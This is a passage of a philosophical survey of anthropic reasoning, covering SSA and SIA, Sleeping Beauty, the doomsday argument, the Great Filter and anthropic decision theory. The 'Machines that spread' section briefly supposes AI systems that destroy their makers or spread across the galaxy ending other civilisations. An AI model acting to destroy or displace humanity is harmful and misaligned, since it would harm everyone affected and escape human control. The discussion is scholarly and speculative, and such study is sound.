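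The analogy is flawed because volunteers exist before anyone draws them, unlike people whom God never creates. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, reports that two defenders of SIA called the idea of a stock of possible people a "just-so story". Thomas adds that even if the story were true, it is unclear how it would help with Beauty, who exists however the coin lands.

Olum has other arguments that don't need the stock. Suppose God creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. Under SSA, your credence in heads before you see your room number is 1/2 whether that smaller number is a billion or one, but zero if nobody is created on heads. Under SIA, your credence falls smoothly to zero as that number shrinks. Or suppose God creates ten humans on heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. Under SSA, a human in one of the first ten rooms has to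 decide whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class. Her credence in heads is 99 per cent if they do and 50 per cent if they don't. It seems strange that she should need to study the minds of chimpanzees when she already knows she isn't one. Under SIA, her credence is 50 per cent either way.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which they find equally plausible. Both imply a finite universe, with a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the second. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

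Suppose they run the experiment anyway, the result favours the smaller universe, and such experiments give the wrong result only once in a billion times. That is a Bayes factor of about a billion, but the philosopher started at a trillion to one for the larger universe and so still favours it by a thousand to one. If the rival theory implied an infinite universe, no finite amount of evidence could change the philosopher's mind.

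Olum accepts the conclusion. If a single theory implied many universes, some of them a trillion times larger than others, everyone would agree that we are almost certainly in a large one, and Olum sees no reason to treat rival theories differently. For those who can't accept this, he suggests lowering the prior probability of a theory in proportion to the size of the universe it implies. Similarly, if a stranger promises you $10 tomorrow for a dollar today, you will probably refuse. You will also refuse if he promises $10 million, so you must think the larger promise much less likely to be honest.

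Such a penalty would exactly cancel SIA's effect in cosmology. It would do the same in Sleeping Beauty if it applied there, so a defender of the answer 1/3 has to apply the penalty to theories but not to coin tosses.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who defended SIA at length in his 2021 essay series *SIA > SSA*, also sides with the presumptuous philosopher, partly because SSA leads to presumptuous conclusions too. In one of Neal's examples, there will be 10¹² humans in all, and if there are intelligent beings on Jupiter, there will be 10¹⁶ of them. Under SSA, if the reference class is all intelligent observers, the fact that you are human lowers the odds of intelligent life on Jupiter by a factor of about 10,000, without any astronomical evidence. Under SIA the odds don't change, because the number of people in your situation is the same either way.

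Neal also distinguishes theories that disagree about how densely observers fill the universe from theories that disagree about its size. In 1983 L. S. Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow ring of the galaxy. Suppose the ring holds a tenth of the stars and the theory starts at even odds against the view that such planets form everywhere. Under SIA, the odds fall to 1 to 10 because the theory implies a tenth as many observers. They return to even when astronomers find that the sun is in the ring. Under SSA, the same discovery raises the odds from even to 10 to 1. John Leslie thought it absurd to deny the theory credit for a correct prediction.

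Neal asks what creatures living in the atmosphere of every star would think. Those in our sun would count the discovery of humans as evidence against a theory that makes planets rare. They would return to even odds if they learned that the sun is in the ring. Similarly, finding a species of fish in an acidic lake doesn't show whether it also lives in other lakes. The creatures' conclusions are the same as those reached under SIA. They can also agree with humans who follow SSA, if both use a reference class containing humans and star creatures, but then the right conclusion about planets depends on how many star creatures there are.

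I find no similar support for SIA when the theories disagree about size, as they do in Bostrom's example, and neither does Neal.

Neal's fallback argument is that we have no good basis for assigning prior probabilities to theories about the size of the universe. He may be right, but physicists who find two such theories equally plausible still need to know whether to run the experiment.

Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) reject SIA in their reply to Olum, *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*. They argue that they can do so without accepting the doomsday argument, because a developed theory of observation selection effects shows that argument to be inconclusive. Their position therefore depends on being free to choose a narrower reference class.

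### Bostrom's hybrid model

Bostrom's 2007 paper applies the same freedom to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Bostrom thinks that the presumptuous philosopher refutes the answer 1/3, and uses a gambling example to refute Lewis's version of 1/2. Beauty wakes, learns that it is Monday, and is told that a fair coin will be tossed ten times. If it lands heads every time, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000 and wakes on a million days in all, forgetting each one. Ten heads has a prior probability of 1/1,024. But if the coin ever landed tails, Monday would be only one awakening among a million, so on Lewis's view learning that it is Monday is very strong evidence for ten heads. By Bostrom's calculation she should be 99.8 per cent confident of ten heads and value the bet at about $800, even though it would be crazy to take it.

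In the hybrid model, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and stays at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom uses the same reasoning as in his repair of the incubator. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, there is exactly one moment when she *knows* that it is Monday, so he argues that she need not adopt her earlier credence of 2/3 in heads, given Monday.

*Sleeping beauty should remain pure*, a post on LessWrong, presses the obvious objection.

 

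If tails would mean a million awakenings, Beauty rules out almost all the awakenings she could have been in on tails when she learns that this is the first. *Sleeping beauty should remain pure* objects that her credence in tails still does not change.

Repeating the experiment raises another problem for the model. If Beauty goes through it for thousands of weeks without ever knowing which week it is, Bostrom agrees that her credence in heads should be about 1/3, since about a third of her actual awakenings follow heads. (For two weeks, the model gives 5/12.) Neal objects that this works only if the researchers also erase her memory of earlier weeks. If she can see the week number, the model treats each week as a single experiment and gives 1/2, although heads still precedes only about a third of her awakenings. A Beauty who can't see the number would then know that reading it would raise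 her credence from 1/3 to 1/2, whatever the number was, which seems unreasonable.

### Using everything you remember

Neal's own proposal, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), does away with sampling. You update on everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only on the fact that *someone* has these memories, leaving out that the someone is you. If each of N observers has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories, the chance that at least one of them does is

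1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ Nε

as long as Nε is small. Your memories therefore favour populous worlds in proportion to N, as under SIA, and no reference class comes into it.

For Beauty, the relevant memories include trivial details of her awakening. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Her exact experience has one chance to occur on heads and two on tails, so her credence in heads is 1/(3 − ε), where ε is the probability of that experience on any given awakening. For any realistic awakening, this is almost exactly 1/3. But if only the fly's direction could vary, ε would be 1/2 and her credence 2/5, and if the awakenings were identical in every respect, her credence would be 1/2. It is strange for the answer to depend on the fly, which has nothing to do with the coin. Neal replies that perfectly identical awakenings are arguably impossible.

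The same thing happens in a large enough universe, where somebody has your memories whichever theory is true, so those memories can't favour one theory over another. Brian Tomasik's proposal ran into this problem too. Neal estimates the number of possible sets of human memories at roughly a 1 followed by thirty billion zeros, far more than the number of observers that could fit in the observable universe. He mostly limits the argument to universes too small to contain duplicates. This is a serious restriction because, by his own account, most current cosmological theories favour an infinite universe.

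### Starting from chances

Peter J. Lewis writes in *Credence and self-location* (2010) that everyone in the debate agrees that some cherished principle must be given up or modified. For people who answer 1/3, it is the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, and for people who answer 1/2, it is David Lewis's principle that credences should match known chances.

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, tries to keep versions of both. In Thomas's account, known chances fix your credences when your evidence picks out no more than one person and time in each possible world. Beauty's evidence does this once she knows that it is Monday, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2. It should also be 1/2 if she learns instead that either the coin landed heads and it is Monday, or it landed tails and it is Tuesday. Before she learns either, heads-Monday must therefore be as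 likely as tails-Monday and as likely as tails-Tuesday, so each gets 1/3.

This argument is better than Elga's in that it doesn't assume Beauty should be indifferent between Monday and Tuesday. Someone who answers 1/2 would have to explain why Beauty should base her credence on the chances on Sunday night but not on Monday, even though her evidence has the same structure both times.

Thomas derives a general rule from this one. Your credence that you are an F, given that you are a G, should be the expected number of Gs that are F divided by the expected number of Gs. This is close to SIA, but it applies only when the chances are known, and nobody knows the chance that a theory of everything is true. Thomas suggests that when we call two theories equally plausible, we may already be taking our own place in the world for granted, which would leave SIA nothing to add. But the rule still favours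 worlds that contain many duplicates of you and your surroundings. Thomas accepts this implication but finds it the least satisfying part of the account.

### Full indexical conditioning

The newest proposal puts the sampling back into Neal's method. Neal had mentioned the idea and dismissed it, because it seemed to require that each person have some "essence" besides their memories. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, develop it under the name full indexical conditioning (FIC). Their reasoner, Alice, asks how probable it is that someone with exactly her memories exists and that, of all the observers in the reference class, she is the one selected:

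P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

The existence term comes from Neal and the sampling term from SSA. With N observers, all equally likely to be Alice, the product is Nε × 1/N = ε. The population size cancels, which removes the presumptuous philosopher's trillion-fold preference for the theory with more observers. The sampling term also preserves the doomsday argument's shift towards early extinction, which SIA, FNC and Thomas's rule all cancel. Brewer and colleagues also apply the method to questions about life elsewhere, including what life's early start on Earth shows.

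To illustrate it, they suppose that Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. Each Welsh person has a chance ε of being Alice, so the likelihood is

(N_Wales × ε) × 1/(N_Wales + N_USA)

which is proportional to the Welsh share of the two populations combined. If she began by thinking every share equally likely, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. That is the wrong conclusion, but a reasonable one for someone who has a single data point and has never seen an atlas.

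Expanding the reference class to everyone in the United Kingdom and North America changes the denominator, but Brewer and colleagues argue that it does not change what Alice learns about the Welsh share of Britain. The Welsh share of the larger class equals the British share of that class times the Welsh share of Britain, and the likelihood is proportional to each factor separately. The same holds for any class that contains Britain, so they conclude that the choice of class makes no difference to substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question.

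An example shows where this fails. Suppose Alice knows that Wales has 3 million people, and thinks it equally likely that the United States has 3 million or 27 million. If the reference class is the people of the two countries, the Welsh share is 3/6 or 3/30, so her birth in Wales favours the smaller US population by 5 to 1. If the class also includes people elsewhere, whom she knows to number a billion, the share is 3/1,006 or 3/1,030, and the odds are only 1.02 to 1. Her confidence in the smaller figure falls from 83 to 51 per cent, though both classes contain everyone the question is about.

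The argument fails here because the factors aren't independent. If the number of outsiders is fixed, a larger United States population reduces the Welsh share of the two countries' combined population but increases the two countries' share of the world's population, and these effects almost cancel. According to the paper's appendix, each factor can be treated separately only if Alice's priors for them are independent, yet the main text describes dependence between priors as the norm in applications of FIC. The reference class problem therefore remains, as the problem of deciding which proportions to treat as independent.

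The same thing happens in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Neal gives Beauty a companion, a prince who wakes on both days however the coin lands. If the reference class contains only Beauty's own awakenings, FIC gives heads a probability of 1/2. Adding the prince's awakenings changes this to 2/5, and including those of all humanity makes it about 1/3. SSA gives the same answers for these classes.

| Principle | Heads, on waking | What it needs | What is hard to accept |
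|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 with a narrow class, about 1/3 with a wide one | A reference class | Eve's confidence that she will not conceive |
| Hybrid model | 1/2 | Observer-moments, and a class that changes as one learns | Learning that it is Monday changes nothing |
| SIA | 1/3 | Equal treatment of possible and actual observers | Near-certainty that the universe is vast |
| FNC | 1/3 | Detailed memories, and a universe without duplicates | A preference for large universes, and no way to test theories of infinite ones |
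| Thomas's chance rule | 1/3 | Known chances | A preference for worlds with many duplicates of oneself |
| FIC | 1/2 with a narrow class, about 1/3 with a wide one | A reference class, or independent priors | Answers that change with outsiders who have no bearing on the question |

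## The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses SSA to estimate how long humanity will last. If it is correct, humanity will probably end sooner than the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and epidemics suggests. Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's unpublished version, was the first to set the argument out clearly in print, in 1989. Several others, including Gott, found it independently.

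The doomsday argument has three premises. The first is that you know roughly your birth rank, meaning your position in the order of all humans ever born. The second is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with every human who will ever live in the reference class. The third is a non-anthropic probability for each possible total number of humans, based on ordinary evidence about the risks we face.

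In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom works through a case with only two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Your birth rank is about 60 billion. Suppose the ordinary evidence makes you 5 per cent confident of the smaller total and 95 per cent confident of the larger. Under SSA, the probability of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and 1 in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 in favour of the smaller total:

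posterior odds = 1,000 × 5:95 = 5,000:95

Your confidence in the smaller total rises from 5 per cent to 5,000/5,095, or about 98 per cent.

The same calculation is uncontroversial for an urn. Someone tosses a coin to choose between an urn with ten numbered balls and one with a million, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The odds are now 100,000 to 1 that the urn holds ten balls. The doomsday argument treats you as a randomly drawn ball and your birth rank as its number. One difference is that a person drawing a ball can work out how probable each number is before looking, whereas nobody has ever known the relevant facts about humanity's prospects without also knowing roughly when they were living. Bostrom tried to construct a case where someone would lack that knowledge by supposing that alien species exist. We would then not know our rank among all observers, but he found that we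 would still know our rank among humans. He calls this a loose end that sceptics may cling to.

The argument's conclusion is also weaker than its name suggests. It shifts probabilities by some factor, and a factor of a thousand would raise the chance of the smaller total from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Leslie took the argument as a reason to work harder against extinction, and that work would change the prior. Even a small total need not mean the end is near, since a much smaller population could take a very long time to produce the remaining births.

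### Gott's intervals

Gott's version does not use a prior. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50 per cent chance that you are in the middle half of its lifetime, so that its remaining life is between a third and three times its current age. For 95 per cent confidence, the range is 1/39 to 39 times its current age. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was about eight years old. The 50 per cent range for its remaining life was roughly 3 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

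Gott applied his method to humanity by counting births instead of years. The population has grown, so a person picked at random from everyone born so far is more likely to come from late in human history than a moment picked at random would be. With 60 billion people born so far, the 95 per cent range for future births is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion. If the population settled at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the chance of humanity ending within 1,200 years would be 75 per cent. Gott put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at no more than about one in a billion.

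Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it uses only a thing's age and ignores everything else we know about it. A terrorist who has parked a truckload of explosives near Stonehenge, for example, shouldn't estimate the monument's future from its age. Gott allowed some exceptions, such as not using the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, but he gave no general rule for when it applies. His version also overlooks a selection effect. If you could have arrived before something began or after it ended, finding it still there is some evidence that it lasts a long time. The Carter-Leslie version avoids the first objection because it starts from a prior, which can include the other things we know.

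### Track records, small samples and babies

Bostrom estimates that he has encountered over a hundred objections to the argument, many inconsistent with each other, and devotes a chapter to those he considers invalid. A common one is that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been wrong. He would have been, but if every human who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of all humans to be born, nine tenths will be right.

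Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver also criticised the argument's record. Suppose each person in a population that ends after 1,000 people guesses that the total will be at most twice their own rank. Then 501 are right and 499 are wrong, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. But this is the boldest guess the argument supports at even odds. If they guess "at most three times my rank", 667 are right, and if they guess "at most thirty times", 967 are right.

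Korb and Oliver also held that a sample of one is too small to matter unless one considers artificially few hypotheses. The urn example shows that one draw can matter a great deal, and adding hypotheses does not remove the effect. Their own example gives equal prior probability to every total number of humans who will ever live, up to 2,048 billion in steps of a billion. A birth rank of 60 billion then reduces the expected total by over 43 per cent, to 562 billion. Bostrom adds that this prior is implausible, and that considering larger populations cannot postpone extinction, since otherwise there would have been no reason to worry during the Cuban missile crisis.

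Mark Greenberg objected that we are necessarily alive now, so people at other times don't belong in the sample. Anyone who asks the question at a given time is alive at that time, but may not know what time it is. The people with emeralds in Leslie's example don't know which century they are in, so they have to consider both.

The "baby paradox", which the mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye first noticed, applies the argument to a single life. In Korb and Oliver's version, you number the minutes from when you first learned that the argument might apply to your lifespan. If you have just learned this, you are in minute one. That would be remarkably early if you had decades to live, so the argument implies that you should expect to die before you finish reading their article.

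Bostrom first replies that the prior probability of dying in the next half-hour is tiny. This defence is weaker than it looks. Suppose the prior is one in ten million, and that you will otherwise live for 40 years, or 21 million minutes. Being in the first minute favours a 30-minute future by a factor of 700,000, which raises the probability of dying within half an hour to nearly 7 per cent. No one should believe the probability is that high, even though it is too low to make you expect to die.

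His second reply, that the calculation leaves out everyone else, is much better. If your reference class includes every moment of every human life, most of those moments belong to long lives, which makes it more likely that yours is long. This exactly offsets the improbability of being so early in a long life, so the ordinary life expectancy figures still apply.

The doomsday argument's effect would also cancel out if we knew enough about aliens. Suppose there are a million species with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion. Under SSA, you are 1,000 times more likely to be human if humans are one of the large species but, given that you are human, 1,000 times less likely to be among the first 200 billion humans. The two factors cancel, leaving the 5 per cent you started with. They don't cancel if we merely suspect that aliens exist and don't know how many species die young.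 Our early position then suggests that more species die young than we thought.

### Who counts as human?

The doomsday argument requires a suitable reference class. If the class contains only people living at about our time, it has the same number of members whether the total number of humans who will ever live is 200 billion or 200 trillion, so the Bayes factor is 1.

Leslie thought the choice of reference class didn't matter much, because you can fit the class to your question. You can count only two-armed humans if you want to know how long they will last, or include descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence if you would call them human. Bostrom objected that this lets one person reach incompatible conclusions. Suppose you are sure that people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. You are very late among humans so far but early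 among people who know this, so the two classes give different probabilities for the same event. Leslie's answer, which he credited to Carter, was to adjust the prior to suit the class, but a single event can have only one prior.

The choice of reference class matters most if something other than biological humans comes after us. Suppose there will be 200 billion humans, followed either by nobody or by 200 trillion digital minds. If those minds belong in the class, your birth rank counts against the second future by about 1,000 to 1. If they don't, the class has 200 billion members in both futures, and your rank is no evidence about whether humanity leaves successors. The argument then supports only the prediction that the last biological human will be born fairly soon, which is compatible with a very long future for our altered or digital descendants. Leslie set this problem aside because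 he doubted that anyone would make machines we might call human in the next few centuries. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people in the field expected machines with human-level thought before 2050.

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, a paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, doubts that the reference class is a special weakness of the doomsday argument, because all reasoning from frequencies has to put things into classes, often without a principled way to choose them. That is true, but an insurer who groups drivers badly will find out from the claims. Nothing we could observe before the end of humanity would reveal that someone had wrongly counted digital minds in the reference class. Bostrom judges the argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason".

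### How SIA cancels the shift

SIA cancels the shift exactly, whatever the reference class. Before you consider your rank, the larger total has 1,000 times as many people you might be, so SIA lowers the odds on the smaller total from 5:95 to 5:95,000. Your rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which returns the odds to 5:95.

| Probability that the total is 200 billion | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
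| From ordinary evidence | 5% | 5% |
| Knowing that you exist, but not your rank | 5% | 0.005% |
| Knowing that your rank is 60 billion | 98% | 5% |

You can also get the last figure in one step. Exactly one person has your birth rank whichever total is right, so SIA gives no reason to favour one total over another.

Bostrom says the best thing about SIA may be that it cancels the doomsday argument. He considers this a poor reason to accept SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. The philosopher doesn't know her rank among all observers in the cosmos, so nothing offsets SIA's preference for the larger universe.

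Thomas gets the same result from known chances. Suppose there is an even chance that humans will total 100 billion or 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. Your rank identifies you, so your credence in the smaller total should match its chance of 1/2. This implies that before you learned your rank, you should have favored the larger total by a million to one. Thomas isn't troubled by this, because we shouldn't trust our intuitions about a situation as strange as having no idea who or when you are.

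Full indexical conditioning keeps the doomsday shift. For Brewer and colleagues, the person whose existence counts as evidence has all of Alice's memories, including knowledge of her birth rank *k*. The probability that someone at that rank has the rest of her memories is ε if the total *N* is at least *k*, however much larger *N* is. Multiplying by the probability of selecting her from all *N* humans gives

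ε × 1/N, for N ≥ k

With totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, the ratio is again 1,000 to 1. The same reasoning applies to the wider genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as Neanderthals. It also works backwards, so a woman who found herself the last human alive should take this as evidence that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this and point out that she would know far more about past populations than we know about future ones, so the evidence would hardly affect her beliefs. But someone who thinks being last is no evidence at all about the number of ancient Egyptians has the same reason to reject the 1/N factor for the future.

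### Importance in place of birth rank

Mogensen proposes a doomsday argument that SIA is supposed to be unable to cancel. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and others have held that we live in a "time of perils", in which humanity can destroy itself but, if it survives the next few centuries, may spread to other planets and be safe for a very long time. If so, anyone who can now change the risk even slightly would be among the most important people in history. Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for good or ill, that they could make, so it doesn't depend on whether they succeed or even try.

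Suppose there will be either 100 billion humans or 100 trillion, and that 10 billion live in the time of perils and are more important than anyone else. Being one of them puts you in the top 10 per cent by importance if the total is 100 billion, and in the top 0.01 per cent if it is 100 trillion. Under SSA, your importance therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. With the same 5 per cent prior, you again end up about 98 per cent confident in the smaller total.

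Mogensen's case against the cancellation starts from the thought "I am here now". Suppose you know that exactly one person occupies your place and time whichever total is right. Under SSA, this thought already favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which cancels SIA's shift towards the larger one. It also implies that you were born before anyone who exists only if the total is large, so learning your exact birth rank doesn't change the odds further, and the original doomsday argument fails. But you can know that you are here now without knowing that you are important. Mogensen argues that discovering your importance favours the smaller total by another factor of 1,000, with nothing left to cancel it.

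The last step seems to be a mistake. In the example, 100 billion people exist whichever total is right, and 10 billion of them are important. Once you know that you are one of those 100 billion, the chance that you are important is one tenth on both hypotheses, so learning that you are important has a Bayes factor of 1. Mogensen gets a factor of 1,000 by comparing you with all 100 trillion people, nearly all of whom you have already ruled out being. If you learn that you are important first, that offsets SIA's preference for the larger total, and "I am here now" then adds nothing. SIA therefore cancels this argument as well.

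The argument remains a problem for people who use SSA with a wide reference class. Mogensen considers whether they could avoid the conclusion by supposing that the danger never falls, so that our time is not unusual. This doesn't help, because a constant risk of 15 per cent a century makes extinction more likely than not within 450 years and over 99 per cent likely within 3,000. He leans towards the other option, which is to doubt that we can affect the risk at all. That makes an early end less likely, but it also weakens the case for trying to prevent one.

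### The Great Filter

SIA also has pessimistic implications. Space is full of stars, yet we see no sign that any civilisation has spread among them. Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents lifeless planets from producing civilisations that do. *The Great Filter* explains that an early filter is behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins, while a late one lies between our stage and the colonisation of space.

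Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that SIA favours a late filter. The argument can be illustrated with two possible worlds, each with a billion suitable planets, of which only one produces a civilisation that spreads. Ten planets reach our stage in the early-filter world, and a million do in the late-filter world. The sky looks equally silent in both, and biology might make you 99 per cent confident of the early filter. But the late-filter world contains 100,000 times as many civilisations like ours, so under SIA the odds go from 99 to 1 against a late filter to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Our chance of getting through is then probably one in a million rather than one in ten.

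In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace asks why SIA escapes the original argument but not the filter argument. The original compares worlds that each have one person at your birth rank. The filter argument compares two worlds that differ in how many planets have people at your stage, and your rank among humans doesn't tell you which planet you are on.

Grace's honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, extended the analysis to SSA and to Neal's full non-indexical conditioning. Grace's summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, explains that Neal's method agrees with SIA here, while SSA's results depend on the reference class. If the class runs from our stage to later ones, SSA favours a barrier between them, much as in the original doomsday argument. If it also includes creatures at earlier stages, SSA favours smaller barriers behind us. Grace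 concluded that we have probably underestimated the barriers ahead, whichever of these principles we use.

Stuart Armstrong at first accepted the argument but then criticised it in *SIA won't doom you* (2010). He argued that a silent sky would not suggest a filter two thousand years after the galaxy formed, but would be overwhelming evidence for one after a trillion years. Because we know roughly how old the galaxy is, we could only be one of the civilisations that reach our stage at about this time. SIA may therefore favour a world in which life started slowly everywhere, many civilisations are only now reaching our stage, and none of them has a filter ahead.

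Armstrong also showed that the result depends on the prior. He considered two early-filter worlds and two late-filter worlds, where one world in each pair has twice as many civilisations at our stage as the other. If all four are equally likely, SIA leaves the probability of a late filter at one half. With another prior, it raises the probability of an early filter from 10 to about 12 per cent. Grace replied that Armstrong had made up for the early filter by giving early-filter worlds more planets, and that for any given number of planets SIA still favours a late filter. This reply seems right about the four-world example, but the point about timing is harder to answer. Armstrong himself expected SIA to increase the chance of doom slightly.

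The strength of the effect also depends on how probable one thinks early filters are. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites an estimate by Sandberg and colleagues in which the uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. Since life could easily be very rare, the absence of visible alien civilizations gives little reason by itself to fear for our future. Almost all of the reason for fear comes from SIA, which nearly rules out theories on which life is extremely rare.

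### Machines that spread

AI could be a late filter if most civilisations at our stage build a machine that destroys them and then stays at home. A machine that spread from star to star wouldn't explain the silence, because unless such machines were very rare, we should see what they have built, or they should have reached Earth long ago. A commenter on Grace's summary concluded that SIA should make us worry less about AI relative to other extinction risks. But if civilisations like ours are rare anyway, the silence isn't evidence about what AI will do to us.

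Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that self-copying probes could cross the galaxy in much less time than its age, so our existence suggests that nobody in the galaxy ever launched any. The astronomer Kipping (2026) extends this argument to the whole expanding universe in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. In his model, each galaxy has some small chance of launching a wave of machines, and regions the wave reaches no longer produce observers like us. Assuming launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the big bang, waves travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had launched one. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

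Under SSA, our being in an untouched region tells us little about how common launches are, because all observers like us are in untouched regions. SIA does favour some rates over others. Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to the launch rate λ, and that a fraction e^(−*k*λ) of the universe is still untouched, where the constant *k* depends on the waves' speed and starting time. The number of observers like us is then proportional to

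λ × e^(−kλ)

The number of civilisations is greatest when *k*λ = 1, because lower rates produce fewer civilisations and higher rates leave less room for them. At that value, 37 per cent of the universe is untouched and the rest is filled.

The peak at 63 per cent depends on the prior. If you start by treating every power of ten for λ as equally likely, SIA makes every filled fraction from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Even with this prior, launches are probably not so rare that they have filled almost nothing.

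Kipping also thinks SIA lends support to the idea of spreading machines. If nothing suppressed observers, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, but we don't see one. Something must therefore be limiting the number of observers or hiding them, though Kipping notes that machines are not the only possibility.

This and the point that a spreading AI would be visible can both be true, depending on how fast the AI spreads. If its machines travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, light from the regions they were rebuilding would reach us long before they did, so we should see them coming if their work is visible from a distance. Machines travelling at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after the first sign of them. In that case, everyone would see a silent sky until shortly before the end, and the AI that ends a civilisation might have been built by another one.

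## Anthropic decision theory: choosing without anthropic probabilities

Two people can agree on all the ordinary evidence about extinction and still disagree about whether humanity will probably end early, because one follows SSA and the other follows SIA. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) argues that the usual tests of a probability can't show which of them is right, but people can often work out what to do anyway. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses only the non-anthropic probabilities, which both sides accept, and what the person choosing cares about.

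### Why the usual tests don't settle it

If researchers ran the Sleeping Beauty experiment a thousand times and the coin landed heads 500 times, there would be 1,500 awakenings, 500 of them after heads. If Beauty said "heads" whenever she woke, she would be right in half of the experiments but at only a third of the awakenings. Both frequencies are correct, and counting more cases wouldn't show which one her credence should match.

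Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, discusses a similar example from Berry Groisman. An experimenter puts one green ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads and two red balls whenever it lands tails. In the long run, he adds a green ball on half of the tosses, but only a third of the balls in the box are green. Groisman used this to show that 1/2 and 1/3 can be the right answers to different questions. Zhang insists that 1/2 is the only right answer because the researchers are asking Beauty about the toss, but counting balls cannot show what the researchers mean.

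Betting arguments seem more promising, because accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss is usually a sign of bad probabilities. Suppose Beauty's credence in tails is always 1/2. On Sunday she will pay 74p for a ticket that pays £1.50 on tails. Each time she wakes, she will sell for 51p a ticket that pays £1 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses 74p and gains 51p. If it lands tails, she gains 76p on the first ticket but loses 49p on each of the two she sold. She loses at least 22p either way, which looks like an argument for a credence of 1/3 in heads when she wakes.

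But Beauty can avoid the loss without changing her credence. She only has to notice that if the coin landed tails she will sell two tickets, in which case 51p is too little. As *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* points out, Joseph Halpern has also constructed a sure loss for people who answer 1/3. Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from general requirements on reasonable belief, doesn't help either, because it constrains how people revise their probabilities but lets them start from different ones.

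Whether Beauty takes her other awakening into account depends on her decision theory. Causal decision theory tells her to consider only what her present choice causes. Evidential decision theory tells her to consider everything her choice is evidence for, including that she makes the same choice on the other day. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and that she cares about her total winnings. The most she will pay is:

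| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50p | 67p |
| SIA | 67p | 80p |

Her willingness to pay up to 67p doesn't show whether she follows SSA or SIA. Armstrong had already argued in his 2012 report, *Anthropics: why probability isn't enough*, that philosophers paid too much attention to anthropic probabilities and too little to whether copies of an agent see their decisions as linked. Game theorists now study similar pairings of probability rules with decision theories. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) pair evidential decision theory with a rule that gives a probability of 1/2, and causal decision theory with a rule that gives 1/3.

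The 80p in the last cell is a mistake by Beauty's own standards. If she pays 75p, she loses 75p on heads and gains 50p in total on tails, so she loses money on average. She has counted the second awakening twice, first in her credence and then in her winnings. SSA does not always protect an evidential decision theorist either. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes a variant of the experiment in which such theorists accept a sure loss whichever answer they give.

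### Three principles

Armstrong's alternative starts from what Beauty would have wanted beforehand. Under his principle of *anthropic diachronic consistency* (consistency over time), an agent can commit herself to a later choice as long as she will remember the commitment and still have the same preferences. Beauty can therefore decide on Sunday what she will do on both Monday and Tuesday, but she can't decide on Monday for Tuesday because the drug will make her forget.

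In the incubator problem, nobody exists beforehand to make a plan. Armstrong covers this case with the principle of *irrelevant outside details*, which says that if two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should choose alike in both, however the problems came about. He asks us to imagine that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and that someone offers to sell her those memories back, just long enough to help her choose. It seems she shouldn't pay, since they would contain nothing she could use. The people in the incubator can therefore choose as if an earlier Beauty had planned for them.

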